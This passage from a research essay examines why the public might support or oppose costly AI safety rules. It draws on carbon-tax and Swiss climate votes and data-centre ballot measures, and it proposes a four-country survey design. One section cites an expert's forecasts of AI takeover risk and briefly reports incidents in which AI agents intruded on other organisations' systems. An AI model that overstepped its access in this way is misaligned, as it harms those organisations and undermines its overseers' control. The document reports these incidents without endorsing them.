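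For a 1% risk that AI kills everyone, the value of removing the risk is then

0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000 per person.

This is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over twenty years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP. The sum counts only the lives of people now alive.

Jones concludes that spending to reduce AI risk is justified even if people give no weight to future generations. In the baseline of the March 2025 draft, the risk arrives after ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy for a selfish population is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year. The figure rises to 29.5% if the policy also counts a future population of the same size, whose members each have twice as much life ahead of them as people alive today.

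These results are hard to reconcile with a simple calculation. According to the draft, spending 15.8% of GDP a year lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person. With GDP per person at $85,000, ten years of this spending would cost about $134,000 per person. The model seems to include ten years of benefits but only one year of costs.

If the cost of all ten years is included, the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety under the baseline assumptions, so a selfish population should spend nothing. Including future people, as Jones does, triples the value at stake and raises the return to about $1.25. At a risk of 5%, the lower of the median estimates that Jones cites from a survey of AI researchers, the return would be about $2 even without counting future people. Whether safety spending needs a moral argument about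 future generations therefore depends on the size of the risk and how much the spending reduces it.

The $100,000 figure itself survives this correction, and it gives a useful test for a costly AI rule. A rule that cost 1% of GDP for ten years would cost each person $8,500. To be worth that to people alive today, it would have to lower their risk of death by

$8,500 / $10,000,000 = 0.085 percentage points,

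or about a twelfth of a 1% risk. A person who believed that a permit system could do this would have a selfish reason to support it. A person who thought that the government would run it too badly to achieve even that would need to care about future generations, or to see a larger danger, before the price made sense.

The sum also leaves out any deaths a delay would cause. Jones found in earlier work that people might reasonably accept fairly large risks from AI if it also lowered mortality, for instance by curing diseases. A rule that postponed those cures could therefore do much more harm than its effect on GDP alone.

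### Carbon taxes in Washington State

Voters in Washington State have twice rejected a price on carbon. Initiative 732 would have taxed fossil fuels and returned the money, mainly through a lower sales tax and payments to low-income workers. It received 41% of the vote in 2016. Initiative 1631 would have charged large emitters a fee and spent the revenue on clean energy and other environmental projects. It received 43% in 2018, after opponents, mostly oil companies, spent about $30 million campaigning against it.

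Surveys had suggested that most Americans supported a carbon tax. Anderson, Marinescu and Shor (2023), in *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?*, estimated that the campaigns in Washington lowered support by 20 percentage points. They used a difference-in-differences method, comparing the change in Washington with the change elsewhere to remove any general trend in opinion.

A loss of the same size would reduce support for mandatory AI safety tests in the AI Policy Institute's poll from 71% to 51%, and for shared international standards from 55% to 35%. The actual loss could be smaller, because a carbon tax raises the price of petrol, which drivers see every week, while the cost of testing AI models would be spread thinly over many products. It could also be larger, because the poll respondents had read only one sentence of criticism and had not seen months of advertising.

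Anderson and colleagues found that resistance to higher energy prices explained why the average precinct voted no, while ideology explained 90% of the variation in votes between precincts. Both can be true because higher prices put off voters across the state, while ideology largely determined which places were more opposed than others.

Ideology can account for 90% of the variation between precincts even if it accounts for much less of the variation between individual voters. Suppose that everyone in a precinct shares the same ideology, and that ideology accounts for only a tenth of the variation between individual voters. If the other influences are unrelated to where people live, they mostly cancel out in the average of a precinct with 500 voters, and ideology accounts for about 98% of the variation between precincts. Trust could have been one of the influences that cancelled out. It could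 also be part of what looks like ideology, since conservative places may trust the government less.

Conservative precincts preferred the 2016 initiative, which returned the money, and liberal precincts preferred the 2018 one, which let the state spend it. This difference may reflect distrust of the government, since people who distrust it have good reason to want their money back. But people who simply want a smaller government do too, and election returns cannot distinguish the two groups.

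So far, AI divides Americans much less along party lines than carbon taxes do. In a study of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) describe AI as not yet strongly polarising in advanced democracies. This could make an AI rule easier to pass. It could also mean that opinions are less settled and a well-funded campaign could change more of them.

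### Two Swiss votes

Switzerland offers a closer comparison because its voters decided on two national climate laws two years apart. In June 2021, 51.6% of voters rejected a revised CO2 Act that would have allowed higher charges on heating fuel, added up to 12 centimes to a litre of petrol and put a charge of 30 to 120 francs on airline tickets. In June 2023, 59.1% accepted a law that committed the country to net-zero emissions by 2050. This law offered subsidies for new heating systems and clean technology and contained no new taxes.

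Voters probably liked the goal but disliked paying for it directly. The subsidies also cost money, but the money came from the general budget.

Support fell during both campaigns. Polls by the institute gfs.bern put support at 60% several weeks before the 2021 vote and at 72% before the 2023 vote, so each law lost about 12 or 13 points by voting day. The visible charges in the 2021 law seem more likely to have lowered support from the start than to have made the campaign more damaging, leaving the law without enough of a margin to survive an ordinary campaign.

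The two votes also differed in other ways. In 2021, two proposals to restrict pesticides were on the same ballot and brought out many rural voters, who tended to oppose the CO2 Act. By 2023, the war in Ukraine had given people a new reason to want less imported oil and gas. The Swiss trust their government more than people in most countries do, and the government backed both laws. High national trust therefore does not guarantee that voters will accept a visible charge, although voters who trusted the government may still have been the most likely to accept it.

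### Votes on data centres

The nearest thing to a vote on AI took place on 3 November 2026, when American towns and counties voted on data centres, buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states to restrict construction. The industry lost almost all of them. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, 2026) reports that its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

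These votes show that many people will not accept the local costs of AI. Capital B reports that opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution. A resident who votes against a data centre expects to avoid those costs, whereas a supporter of a costly AI rule agrees to bear a cost. The town may give up some tax revenue and jobs, but for most voters the restriction probably looks like a saving. In the illustrative model, c is close to zero or negative, so people can vote for the restriction without trusting a regulator or caring about future generations.

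The restrictions also do little to make AI safer. A company that cannot build a data centre in one county can build it in another and train the same model there without any additional testing. A voter who thinks the danger from AI is exaggerated could still vote against a data centre because it is noisy and raises the price of electricity. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that only 14% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on household utility costs.

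Local costs may not explain all opposition to data centres. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 57% of voters preferred banning local data centres to allowing them with no AI-specific rules. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative was data centres whose AI systems had to meet safety, security and transparency rules, with protections against extreme risks and help for workers. None of those conditions would lower a water or electricity bill, so some opponents seem to be objecting to unregulated AI. But the question put no price on the safeguards, so voters could choose them without agreeing to pay anything.

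## How to adapt the climate designs to AI across countries

Climate researchers have already developed most of what a survey would need to compare trust and values as explanations of public support for AI regulation. The design below is a proposal that nobody has carried out. Respondents in four countries would answer questions about trust and future generations, then rate five AI rules whose cost, enforcer and beneficiaries vary at random. Some differences between AI and climate policy would remain in any design, but many weaknesses of existing AI surveys come from wording, question order and sample size, which researchers can change.

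### Trust and concern come first

Fairbrother and colleagues asked about trust at the end of their four-country climate survey, and Lundgren and Tallberg asked about it after their experiment on AI rules. By then respondents had been judging policies for several minutes, and disliking a policy can lower a person's opinion of the government behind it. The new survey should therefore measure trust and concern before showing respondents any rules.

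Asking about trust first may prompt people to consult their trust when they judge the rules. A week's gap between the two parts would reduce this effect. A random tenth of the sample could also answer the trust questions last, to show whether the order still makes a difference.

Respondents would separately rate their trust in their government, the companies building advanced AI, independent scientists and international organisations. A single question about trust in general would blend these ratings. Across the seven countries that Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed, confidence in government and confidence in technology companies correlated at 0.44, although in the illustrative model they have opposite effects on support for a rule.

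A survey can measure trust in government with four of the nine questions that Fairbrother and colleagues used in their European experiment: whether politicians tell the truth, do their jobs well, keep their word and try to serve the country. With only small changes, the same four can measure trust in scientists and international organisations. Trust in labs needs separate questions about what the companies would do without a law, such as "If a company found that its new AI system was unsafe, and no law applied, how likely is it that the company would hold the system back?"

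In the European experiment, the three questions on which a high score meant distrust gave different results from the other six. Labelling both ends of every answer scale, for example from "very dishonest" to "very honest", would avoid this problem because respondents would have no statement to agree with and no reversed wording to misread.

Concern for future generations also needs four questions. Two can repeat the climate survey's questions about how often respondents think about future people and how much they care about them. A third could ask how much it matters to respondents whether people born after 2100 live good lives, and a fourth could ask how much it would bother respondents to learn that those people will live worse lives than people do now. None of the four should mention sacrifice, regulation or extinction, because the answers would then partly measure support for the rules.

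Why four? If the questions on a scale correlate with one another at r on average, a scale of k questions has a reliability of about

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

The nine European trust questions had a reliability of 0.91, which implies an average correlation of about 0.53 between questions. Four such questions would have a reliability of 0.82. The two concern questions correlated at 0.48 in Spain, the lowest figure in the climate survey, and four questions with that correlation would have a reliability of 0.79. With four questions on each, the survey would measure trust and concern about equally well, so neither could appear to explain support better merely because the other was badly measured. A pilot would have to confirm that the new questions correlate this well.

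The first part should also record how dangerous people think AI is, where they stand politically and whether they support the governing party.

### Five rules, with and without a price

Each respondent would rate all five rules in random order, from 0 (completely oppose) to 10 (completely support). Unlike a forced choice, this would let respondents oppose all five.

| Rule | What everyone reads | How the cost reaches households |
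|---|---|---|
| Licence | A company would need a licence before it could train or release one of the most powerful AI systems. | New products arrive later and companies pass on the fees. |
| Mandatory testing | Outside inspectors would test each powerful system, and the company would have to fix any dangerous fault before release. | Companies pass on the cost of the tests. |
| Liability | A company would have to pay for any serious harm its AI causes, even if it had been careful. | Companies buy insurance and raise their prices. |
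| Compute limit | No company could use more than a fixed amount of computing power to train an AI system. | AI services improve more slowly, so businesses that use them save less. |
| Pause | For five years, no company could train an AI system more powerful than today's. | Businesses wait for better AI and the savings it would bring. |

Each respondent would also see a price for two or three of the five rules, chosen at random. Every rule would have the same price, half a per cent of a typical household's annual income in that country. That is $400 a year where a typical household earns $80,000. Using the same price makes the rules comparable, which the European wordings did not allow.

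If a rule is described without a price, respondents will imagine a cost of their own. Fairbrother and colleagues had to infer these imagined costs by comparing versions of a policy, but the AI survey can ask about them directly. After seeing the last rule, respondents would estimate how much one of the rules shown without a price would cost a household like theirs.

Respondents should also say whether they believed the stated price. A person who distrusts the government may read that a rule will cost $400 and expect it to cost $1,000. If distrustful people turn against rules with a stated price mainly because they expect the real price to be higher, then trust affects support through expected costs. If they believe the price and still turn against the rule, they probably doubt its benefit.

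### The licence as a respondent would see it

The enforcer and beneficiaries would stay the same for all five rules a person rates, so the text would introduce them only once. The text for the licence could read as follows.

| Part of the text | Wording | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | "Parliament has agreed on new rules for the most powerful AI systems, including the tests, the fines and the budget. Three bodies had equal support to enforce them. Parliament drew lots, with the same chance for each, and the winner was ..." | "a new government agency", "a panel of independent scientists" or "an international organisation" |
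| Danger | "Experts see a 1 in 100 chance that an AI system built in the next five years will lead to a disaster that kills a million people. The rules would apply for five years and aim to prevent this. The victims would be ..." | "people alive today" or "people born after 2100" |
| Rule | "A company would need a licence before it could train or release one of the most powerful AI systems." | Nothing |
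| Cost | "The licence would delay new products and raise prices. A typical household would pay about $400 more a year for the next five years." | Present or absent |
| Question | "How much do you oppose or support this rule?" | Nothing |

The text states how large the danger is but says only that the rules "aim" to prevent it. If it said the rules would succeed, people's support would not depend on trust, as in the British survey that told people exactly how many lives each policy would save.

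In both versions of the danger, the rules stay in force for five years. Otherwise, changing the victims would also change how long people must rely on the government, and in the American pension experiment, distrustful people reacted badly to a long wait. The drawback is an odd story in which a system built soon kills nobody for more than seventy years. Researchers should ask respondents in a pilot whether they find the story believable, and try other versions if they don't.

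The list of enforcers excludes AI companies because a company that polices itself is not under a binding legal limit. The analysis would still include trust in AI companies, because people who trust them may think the rules are unnecessary.

### A danger reduced or a rule announced

The climate survey's comparison between a goal achieved and a policy announced carries over with one repair. Fairbrother and colleagues left the announced policies in that comparison unspecified, which may have lowered people's confidence in them. In the AI version, two randomly chosen halves of the sample would read about the same licence:

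- "Suppose the licence comes into force and the chance of an AI disaster falls by half. How confident are you that people's lives will be better as a result?"
- "Suppose the government announces the licence and says it will cut the chance of an AI disaster by half. How confident are you that people's lives will be better as a result?"

The difference in average confidence would measure doubt that the licence would do what the government says. If that doubt comes from distrust, it should be larger among people who trust the government less. The gap in the climate survey was 0.59 points on an 11-point scale, or about 0.24 standard deviations if the standard deviation was 2.5 points. An overall gap of that size might reflect gaps of 0.34 standard deviations among distrustful people and 0.14 among trusting people. If the gap were the same in both groups, the doubt would come from something else,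 such as a belief that no inspector can recognise a dangerous model.

This question should come after the five ratings, because it tells people what the licence is supposed to achieve.

### What an enforcer's name gives away

If support for the licence is higher when scientists enforce it than when a government agency does, the reason may be that people trust scientists more. But people may also assume that scientists would be stricter, or that a panel of scientists would cost less than an agency.

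Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, describe the condition that rules out such explanations. Two versions of a text are information equivalent if they change what respondents believe about the feature under study and leave their beliefs about everything else the same. If B stands for a respondent's beliefs about the background, then

B (after reading version 1) = B (after reading version 2).

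Random assignment does not ensure this. It makes the two groups alike, but each group can still infer things that are not in its text.

Dafoe and colleagues showed how readily people infer details that a survey doesn't state. They asked 3,080 Americans about a country that was developing nuclear weapons, described either as a democracy or as not a democracy. People who read the "democracy" version also thought the country was richer, more likely to be mostly white and Christian, and more likely to be an American ally. The two groups differed on all ten background beliefs in the survey. People were less willing to attack a democracy, but in principle any of these other beliefs could have been the reason.

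They then tried three remedies. Asking people to treat the situation as a general one did not help. Stating some background facts, such as whether the country was an ally, brought beliefs about those facts closer together but left beliefs about religion and wealth as far apart as before. The best remedy was a story in which luck determined whether a fragile democracy survived. A gunman shot the president. In one version the president died and the army took over, and in the other the president survived and the country remained a democracy. Readers who accept that the outcome was luck have little reason to draw conclusions from it about the country's wealth or religion.

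The licence text combines the last two remedies. In it, parliament has already settled the tests, the fines and the budget, and a random draw decides who enforces the rules. The text includes the words "with the same chance for each" to avoid a problem that Dafoe and colleagues report. In an experiment about childcare at work, a lottery decided who got a place, yet winners and losers still formed different opinions of the firm. Participants were not told the odds, so winners may have assumed that the firm offered many places and losers that it offered few.

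Even if a draw decides who enforces the rules, respondents may expect scientists to fail more systems than an agency would under identical tests. This is not a problem if the study is meant to help a government choose an enforcer, because the government wants to know the whole effect on support, including the effect of expected strictness. But a researcher who wants to isolate trust has to hold expected strictness constant.

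Showing a random half of respondents this sentence would serve both purposes: "Whichever body won the draw, it would refuse about one application in ten." Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018), in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, recommend giving or withholding information in this way to learn how an effect arises. If scientists lead the agency by 0.5 points without the sentence and by 0.3 points with it, respondents' assumptions about how strict each body would be probably account for about 0.2 points of the lead.

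The stated price works less well as a check on assumed costs. If people assume that scientists are cheaper, stating the same price for every enforcer should shrink the scientists' lead. But the heuristic theory predicts that a stated price makes people rely more on trust, which should widen the lead. The two effects could cancel out.

It is therefore better to ask people what they assumed. Respondents in *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) read a description of a candidate for mayor and guessed the candidate's party. Respondents in the AI survey could guess how many of ten applications the enforcer would refuse, how long a decision would take and what the licence would cost a household. Dafoe and colleagues call such questions placebo tests, because the enforcer's name should not affect the answers. If it does, the direction of the difference shows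 which way the result is biased. Respondents who read the sentence about refusals should skip the question about refusals.

This problem could be worse for AI than for most policies. Dafoe and colleagues expect people to infer more from a label when they know little about what it names, and nobody has any experience of a new AI agency. Naming an existing regulator would give people some knowledge to draw on, but they would then be judging its past as well.

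Existing AI surveys have dealt with only part of this. Lundgren and Tallberg designed their experiment with information equivalence in mind, introducing each use of AI with a benefit and a risk of similar length and describing all the options in parallel, neutral wording. These steps prevent the text from favouring an option, but people could still assume that technology firms would write laxer rules, so the slight preference for government may partly be a preference for strictness.

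Drawing lots also has a disadvantage. Respondents thought the story about the president was much more typical of the Middle East and North Africa than of Western Europe, so its results may hold only for countries like the one they imagined. Similarly, a parliament that draws lots may seem careless and lower support for the rules under any enforcer. This would bias the comparison between enforcers only if it bothered people more for one of them.

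### Choosing the countries

The countries should differ in trust and in their position in the AI industry. Industry position matters because a limit on AI means something different in a country whose own companies it would restrain. Lundgren and Tallberg chose their seven countries partly by whether they ranked among the world's top ten in AI. Combining that criterion with the Pew survey's figures on whether people trust their own country to regulate AI gives four candidates.

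| | Higher trust | Lower trust |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI industry | Germany (about two-thirds or more) | United States (44%) |
| Smaller AI industry | South Africa (about two-thirds or more) | Greece (22%) |

These labels describe only trust on AI. South Africans have much less confidence in their government in general than in technology companies, so the country may fall in another column based on the survey's own trust questions.

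Four countries are too few to show that having a large AI industry affects public attitudes, since they also differ in wealth, language and politics. But they can show whether a pattern repeats in very different places. If stating a price lowers support among distrustful people in all four, the result is unlikely to depend on something peculiar to one country.

The researchers should also record, before the survey begins, whether each government favours binding AI rules. Where a government opposes them, people with high trust may adopt its position, as they seem to have done in Poland. If the researchers pooled the four countries, they would wrongly count this as evidence against the trust explanation.

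China would be an interesting fifth country because it has a leading AI industry and very high reported trust. However, some respondents may not feel free to criticise the government, and if nearly everyone reports high trust, there will be few distrustful respondents to compare them with.

### Checking that translated scales match

A question's meaning can change in translation. If "competent" becomes a word closer to "qualified", a person could give politicians a high score without trusting them. Translators should work independently and then reconcile their versions. A few dozen people in each country should then explain in their own words what they took the questions to mean.

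Statistics can catch some of what the translators miss. The standard method treats the answer to each question as

answer = starting level + slope × trust + noise.

The slope is how much the answer rises as a person's underlying trust rises. The starting level is how high people tend to answer at a given level of trust. The researcher fits this model in all the countries at once, first letting slopes and starting levels differ between countries and then forcing the slopes to be equal. If the model fits almost as well with equal slopes, answers rise with trust at about the same rate in every country. A common rule of thumb is that the comparative fit index, a measure of fit, should drop by no more than 0.01. The researcher then tests the starting levels in the same way.

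Researchers can compare how strongly trust is associated with support in different countries if the questions have equal slopes. To compare average levels of trust, they also need equal starting levels, which are harder to achieve because some populations give higher scores to everything. If one question doesn't meet these requirements, researchers can let its slope or starting level differ between countries and rely on the other questions.

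A full test of this kind needs a scale with at least four questions, because the model fits any three questions perfectly within a single country. A single question cannot be tested at all. Fairbrother and colleagues, in their main climate analysis, measured trust in government with one question, as did Lundgren and Tallberg, so we cannot tell from the responses whether the question meant the same thing in each country.

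Even a perfectly translated scale can be noisier in one country than in another. Suppose that one standard deviation of real trust goes with 0.5 standard deviations more support in both Germany and South Africa, but that the trust scale has a reliability of 0.9 in Germany and 0.6 in South Africa. The survey would then find

- in Germany, 0.5 × √0.9 ≈ 0.47
- in South Africa, 0.5 × √0.6 ≈ 0.39

and a reader might conclude that trust matters less to South Africans. The four-institution trust index in the climate survey had a reliability of at least 0.72 in every country, which still leaves room for a difference of this kind. Researchers should publish the reliability of each scale in each country and correct the coefficients for it, or use a model that estimates the link between the underlying attitudes directly.

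Standardising can also mislead, because a difference of one standard deviation in trust is small in a country where everyone trusts the government about equally and large in a country where trust varies widely. The results should therefore also appear in the original scale points.

### How many people to ask

Suppose first that each person rates a single rule. Half see a price and half do not, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. The number of people needed is

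N = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d².

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For d = 0.2, N is 4 × 7.84 / 0.04 = 784.

The heuristic theory also predicts that the price will matter more to distrustful people. To test this, the researcher could split the sample at the median level of trust and compare the effect of the price in the two halves. An interaction of 0.2 would mean, for example, that the price lowers support by 0.3 standard deviations among distrustful people and by 0.1 among trusting ones. There are now four groups, each half as large as before, and the noise in all four adds up. The 4 in the formula becomes 16:

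N = 16 × 7.84 / 0.04 = 3,136.

Interactions are often smaller than the effects they modify, which makes them even harder to detect. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) that the standard error of an interaction is twice that of a main effect. If the interaction is also half as large as the main effect, the study needs sixteen times as many people, which here means 12,544 instead of 784. With only 784, it would have about a 10% chance of finding the interaction. According to the research methods blog Data Colada, if 100 people are enough to detect an effect, it takes 800 to show that the effect is 70% weaker under another condition.

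There are two ways to reduce the required sample size. One is to use the full trust scale instead of a median split, which treats mildly and deeply distrustful people as the same. If trust follows a bell curve and the price's effect changes steadily with trust, this reduces the sample from 3,136 to about 2,000.

The other is to ask each person about several rules. Some people are generous to every proposal and others to none, and this adds noise when different people see different versions. When the same person rates two rules with a price and three without, or the reverse, that noise largely drops out. In the European experiment, such general leanings made up about a third of the variation in answers. People also differ in how much they mind a price for reasons unrelated to trust, and more questions cannot remove that variation. If its standard deviation is 0.3, the number needed with a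 median split is

N = 784 × (0.3² + ⅔ × (½ + ⅓)) ≈ 506.

Asking each person for five ratings helps less in estimating the effects of the enforcer and the beneficiaries, because these stay the same across all five, though averaging the ratings still removes some noise. Detecting an interaction of 0.2 between concern and who benefits would take about 1,460 people. Detecting one of the same size between trust and the enforcer would take about 2,200, because comparing two of the three enforcers uses only two-thirds of the sample. The trust interaction may also be smaller than 0.2, since people with more confidence in the United Nations preferred international AI rules only slightly more than others did in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey.

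A sample of 2,200 in each country, or 8,800 in all, would therefore cover the main tests. Seeing a price on one rule might change how people judge the next, so the researchers should repeat the analysis with only the first rule each person rated. This check needs 3,136 people, so it would use the combined sample from the four countries. The comparison between a danger reduced and a rule announced needs the same number, because each person answers it only once.

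These numbers assume that every interview counts equally. In the seven-country survey, the weights that corrected for missing groups varied so much in South Africa that, by a standard approximation, the 2,026 interviews there were about as precise as 306 unweighted ones. In Germany, 2,010 interviews were about as precise as 1,960 unweighted ones. The same kind of online panel in South Africa would need more than 14,000 interviews to match 2,200 unweighted ones. It would be more sensible to interview people with little schooling by telephone or in person.

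Careless answers also reduce precision. If three in ten people answer at random, an effect of 0.2 shrinks to 0.14 and the required sample doubles. The share of people counted as careless depends heavily on the test. Only 1.3% failed a simple instruction to select a particular answer in *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation*, while 39% failed the trickier test in the seven-country survey. The AI survey should include an easy check before the rules and report the results with and without those who fail it.

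### Which results would favour which explanation

Researchers should publish the following table before the survey begins, because if they see the data first, they can usually find an interpretation that suits them. The table combines the ratings from all four countries.

| Explanation favoured | When the rule has a price | When the victims are people born after 2100 | When scientists replace the government agency |
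|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Support falls more among people who distrust the government | The change in support does not depend on concern | Support rises more among people who distrust the government |
| Values | Support falls more among people with little concern for future generations | Support falls more among people with little concern | The change in support does not depend on trust |
| Both | Support falls more among people with low trust and among people with low concern | Support falls more among people with little concern | Support rises more among people who distrust the government |
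| Neither | Any fall is the same whatever people's trust or concern | The change in support does not depend on concern | The change in support does not depend on trust |

An interaction would count as "more" if it is at least 0.1 standard deviations and its 95% confidence interval excludes zero. It would count as absent if the whole interval lies below 0.1. The researchers should report any other result as undecided and not add it to the "neither" row. With 8,800 people, the margin of error would be roughly 0.03 for the interaction between price and trust, 0.06 for concern and who benefits, and 0.07 for trust and the enforcer. The same pattern should also appear in at least three of the four countries.

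The results in the columns may conflict. If distrustful people react more to a price but not to a change of enforcer, they may distrust every institution, or general suspicion may make them dislike paying for anything. The answers about scientists and international organisations would help distinguish these explanations. The reaction to a change of enforcer is stronger evidence for trust because researchers assign the enforcer at random, whereas people's reactions to a price can also reflect their income and upbringing.

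Placing the victims after 2100 might also reduce support mainly among distrustful people, even though the rules last five years in both versions. That would favour trust over values as the explanation, because it would suggest that these people doubt any claim about the distant future, including the experts' warning.

A result in the "neither" row would still be informative. Support might depend on people's fear of AI, their view of who would unfairly bear the cost, or their distrust of the labs. Aghion and colleagues' work on regulation suggests distrust of the labs. If it applies here, people who distrust the labs should favour all five rules, and trust in the government should make little difference.

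Everyone rates both the licence and the pause, so the ratings can also test whether distrustful people prefer a pause to a licence. A pause requires less skill from officials. If distrustful people doubt officials' competence, they should rate the pause higher relative to the licence than trusting people do. Because each person gives both ratings, a little over 1,000 people would be enough to detect a difference of 0.2, so the test could be run separately in each country.

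## Where the comparison with climate policy breaks down

AI differs from climate change in several ways that could distort the results of a survey modeled on climate surveys. Researchers can correct most of these distortions by asking better questions or timing their interviews well, but two problems are harder to fix. Nobody knows what an AI safety rule would cost a household, and what it means to trust the government depends on the government's position on AI, which could soon change.

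### Danger within years

Climate policy costs people money decades before most of its benefits arrive, so concern for future generations is a natural measure of the values behind support for it. Some AI experts expect disaster much sooner. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, said in a Toronto lecture that November that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he means that AI systems would be in charge and nobody, including the American president, could stop them.

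Paul Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026). In an interview, he gave a one-in-three chance that AI able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if there is no slowdown (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). The second figure is higher because an AI system might have that ability and never use it. Christiano also told his audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room (Gibbs, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, 2026).

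Anyone who believes this has a selfish reason to support a costly AI rule. Suppose a person accepts the 10% figure and thinks a takeover would be as likely as not to kill them. Their chance of dying from AI in the next year is then 5%. At the value of $10 million per life that American agencies use, a rule that costs them $400 a year is worth having if it lowers that chance by

$400 / $10,000,000 = 0.004 percentage points,

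which is less than a thousandth of the danger.

In a sample full of such people, concern for future generations would hardly predict support. A researcher might conclude that values are irrelevant, even though many respondents could be thinking of strangers alive today. But few people seem to share Christiano's forecast. The median American in Coleman and colleagues' study put the chance of human extinction at 5% for the whole century.

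Researchers can ask respondents when they expect serious harm from AI, and how much they care about living strangers and about people not yet born. If values drive support, concern for people not yet born should increase support mainly among respondents who expect the harm after their own lifetime, while concern for living strangers should increase it among all respondents.

Researchers can also use age to test whether self-protection drives support. If it does, moving the danger from next year to 2056 should reduce support most among the old. An 80-year-old has a good reason to pay for protection against a disaster next year but little selfish reason to pay for protection against one in 2056. Researchers should look separately at people without children, because grandparents may be thinking of their families.

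### A cost that nobody can state

A carbon price is easy to express as a household cost. Burning a litre of petrol releases about 2.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so a tax of $50 a tonne adds roughly 12 cents a litre. Researchers can vary the tax, and respondents can picture paying it.

AI safety has no unit of measurement like the tonne of carbon dioxide. A government could tax the computing power used to train AI systems, but a system trained with a lot of it may be harmless and one trained with less may be dangerous, so the tax would not track danger the way a carbon price tracks emissions.

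It is also unclear who would pay. ITIF argues that families would miss out on cheaper products and medical breakthroughs, while a supporter of the same rule could reply that the labs would pay for testing out of their profits. The possible amounts vary widely. If outside testing cost $1 billion a year and companies passed it all on, each of the roughly 130 million American households would pay less than $8. A rule that lowered GDP by 1% would cost the average person about $850.

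The price researchers choose could therefore determine how much trust appears to matter. In the illustrative model, trust makes little difference to support for a very cheap rule, a large difference at a moderate cost and a smaller one at a very high cost. Two careful teams could reach opposite conclusions about trust because one assumed $8 and the other $850.

AI safety rules have no price per tonne, which weakens the comparison with carbon taxes more than the comparison with climate policy as a whole. An efficiency standard for fridges has no such price either, and the European experiment by Fairbrother and colleagues still found that a vague mention of cost put off distrustful people most. To learn how far this result depends on the amount, researchers should show people randomly chosen prices, such as $10, $100 or $1,000 a year, and vary whether the text says that companies, customers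 or taxpayers will pay. Uncertainty about the true cost does little to weaken the comparison if trust matters at all three prices, but if it matters only at $1,000, the trust explanation applies only to expensive rules.

### The three roles of AI companies

Oil companies sell the fuels that cause warming and have to obey climate rules, but the public can learn about warming from scientists who do not work for them. AI companies also create the danger and would have to obey safety rules, but they control much of the information about what their systems can do. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) describes incidents in which AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' systems. Outsiders depended heavily on the AI companies' accounts of the incidents.

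Trust in a lab can therefore push support in opposite directions. People who think the labs are careful see less need for a rule. People who think the labs are honest may take their warnings seriously and see more need for one. In the illustrative model, let confidence in the government and the weight on future people both be 0.5:

- A trusting person thinks the labs would probably prevent the harm (q = 0.7) but believes their warnings (H = 3,000). The rule's expected benefit is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 3,000 = 225.
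- A distrustful person thinks the labs are reckless (q = 0.2) but suspects them of exaggerating what their products can do (H = 1,100). The expected benefit is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 1,100 = 220.

A survey with one question about trust in labs would find almost no difference between these people and miss both of their reasons.

An index that pools trust in several institutions makes the problem worse. In the American survey by Bullock and colleagues, the coefficients for trust in governments and trust in AI companies have opposite signs and would almost cancel if averaged, to roughly −0.04. The climate survey's four-institution index, which combined parliament with business, could hide opposing effects in the same way if researchers reused it for AI.

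Besides asking whether the companies would hold back an unsafe system, researchers should ask whether those companies would tell the public about a dangerous flaw and obey a law. The last question matters because a rule doesn't protect anyone if companies evade it.

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). With distrust this common, a yes-or-no question would put most respondents in the same group. A graded scale would at least separate mild suspicion from complete distrust.

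### Answers without settled opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that many people answer questions about policy without having a settled view. His evidence came from a survey that asked the same Americans the same questions roughly every two years. On a typical issue, only about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

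Suppose that a share s of the public has a fixed view and everyone else answers as if tossing a coin. The share on the same side both times is then

s + (1 − s) / 2.

If this is 0.65, s is 0.3, so fewer than a third of people have a real opinion.

The other 70% might instead have real opinions that change, and Converse used a third interview to test this. If people gradually change their minds, the share on their original side should keep falling, from the 65% observed after two years to about 55% after four. If people are guessing, the share should still be 65% after four years, because each new guess is independent of the last.

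Converse found that people's first answers predicted their third answers as well as their second answers did. The guessing model almost perfectly fitted the answers to a question about whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electricity. He estimated that less than 20% of the electorate had a fixed view on this question.

Later researchers confirmed that answers are unstable but disagreed about why. Zaller and Feldman (1992) report that only 45% to 55% of people gave the same answer to typical questions six months apart, when about 30% would have done so by chance. If everyone either had a fixed view or guessed, these figures would mean that 21% to 36% had a fixed view. But *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, a re-analysis of the interviews that Converse used, rejects the conclusion that so few people have real attitudes. A person who mildly favours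 a policy might support it in most interviews and oppose it in one, without ever guessing.

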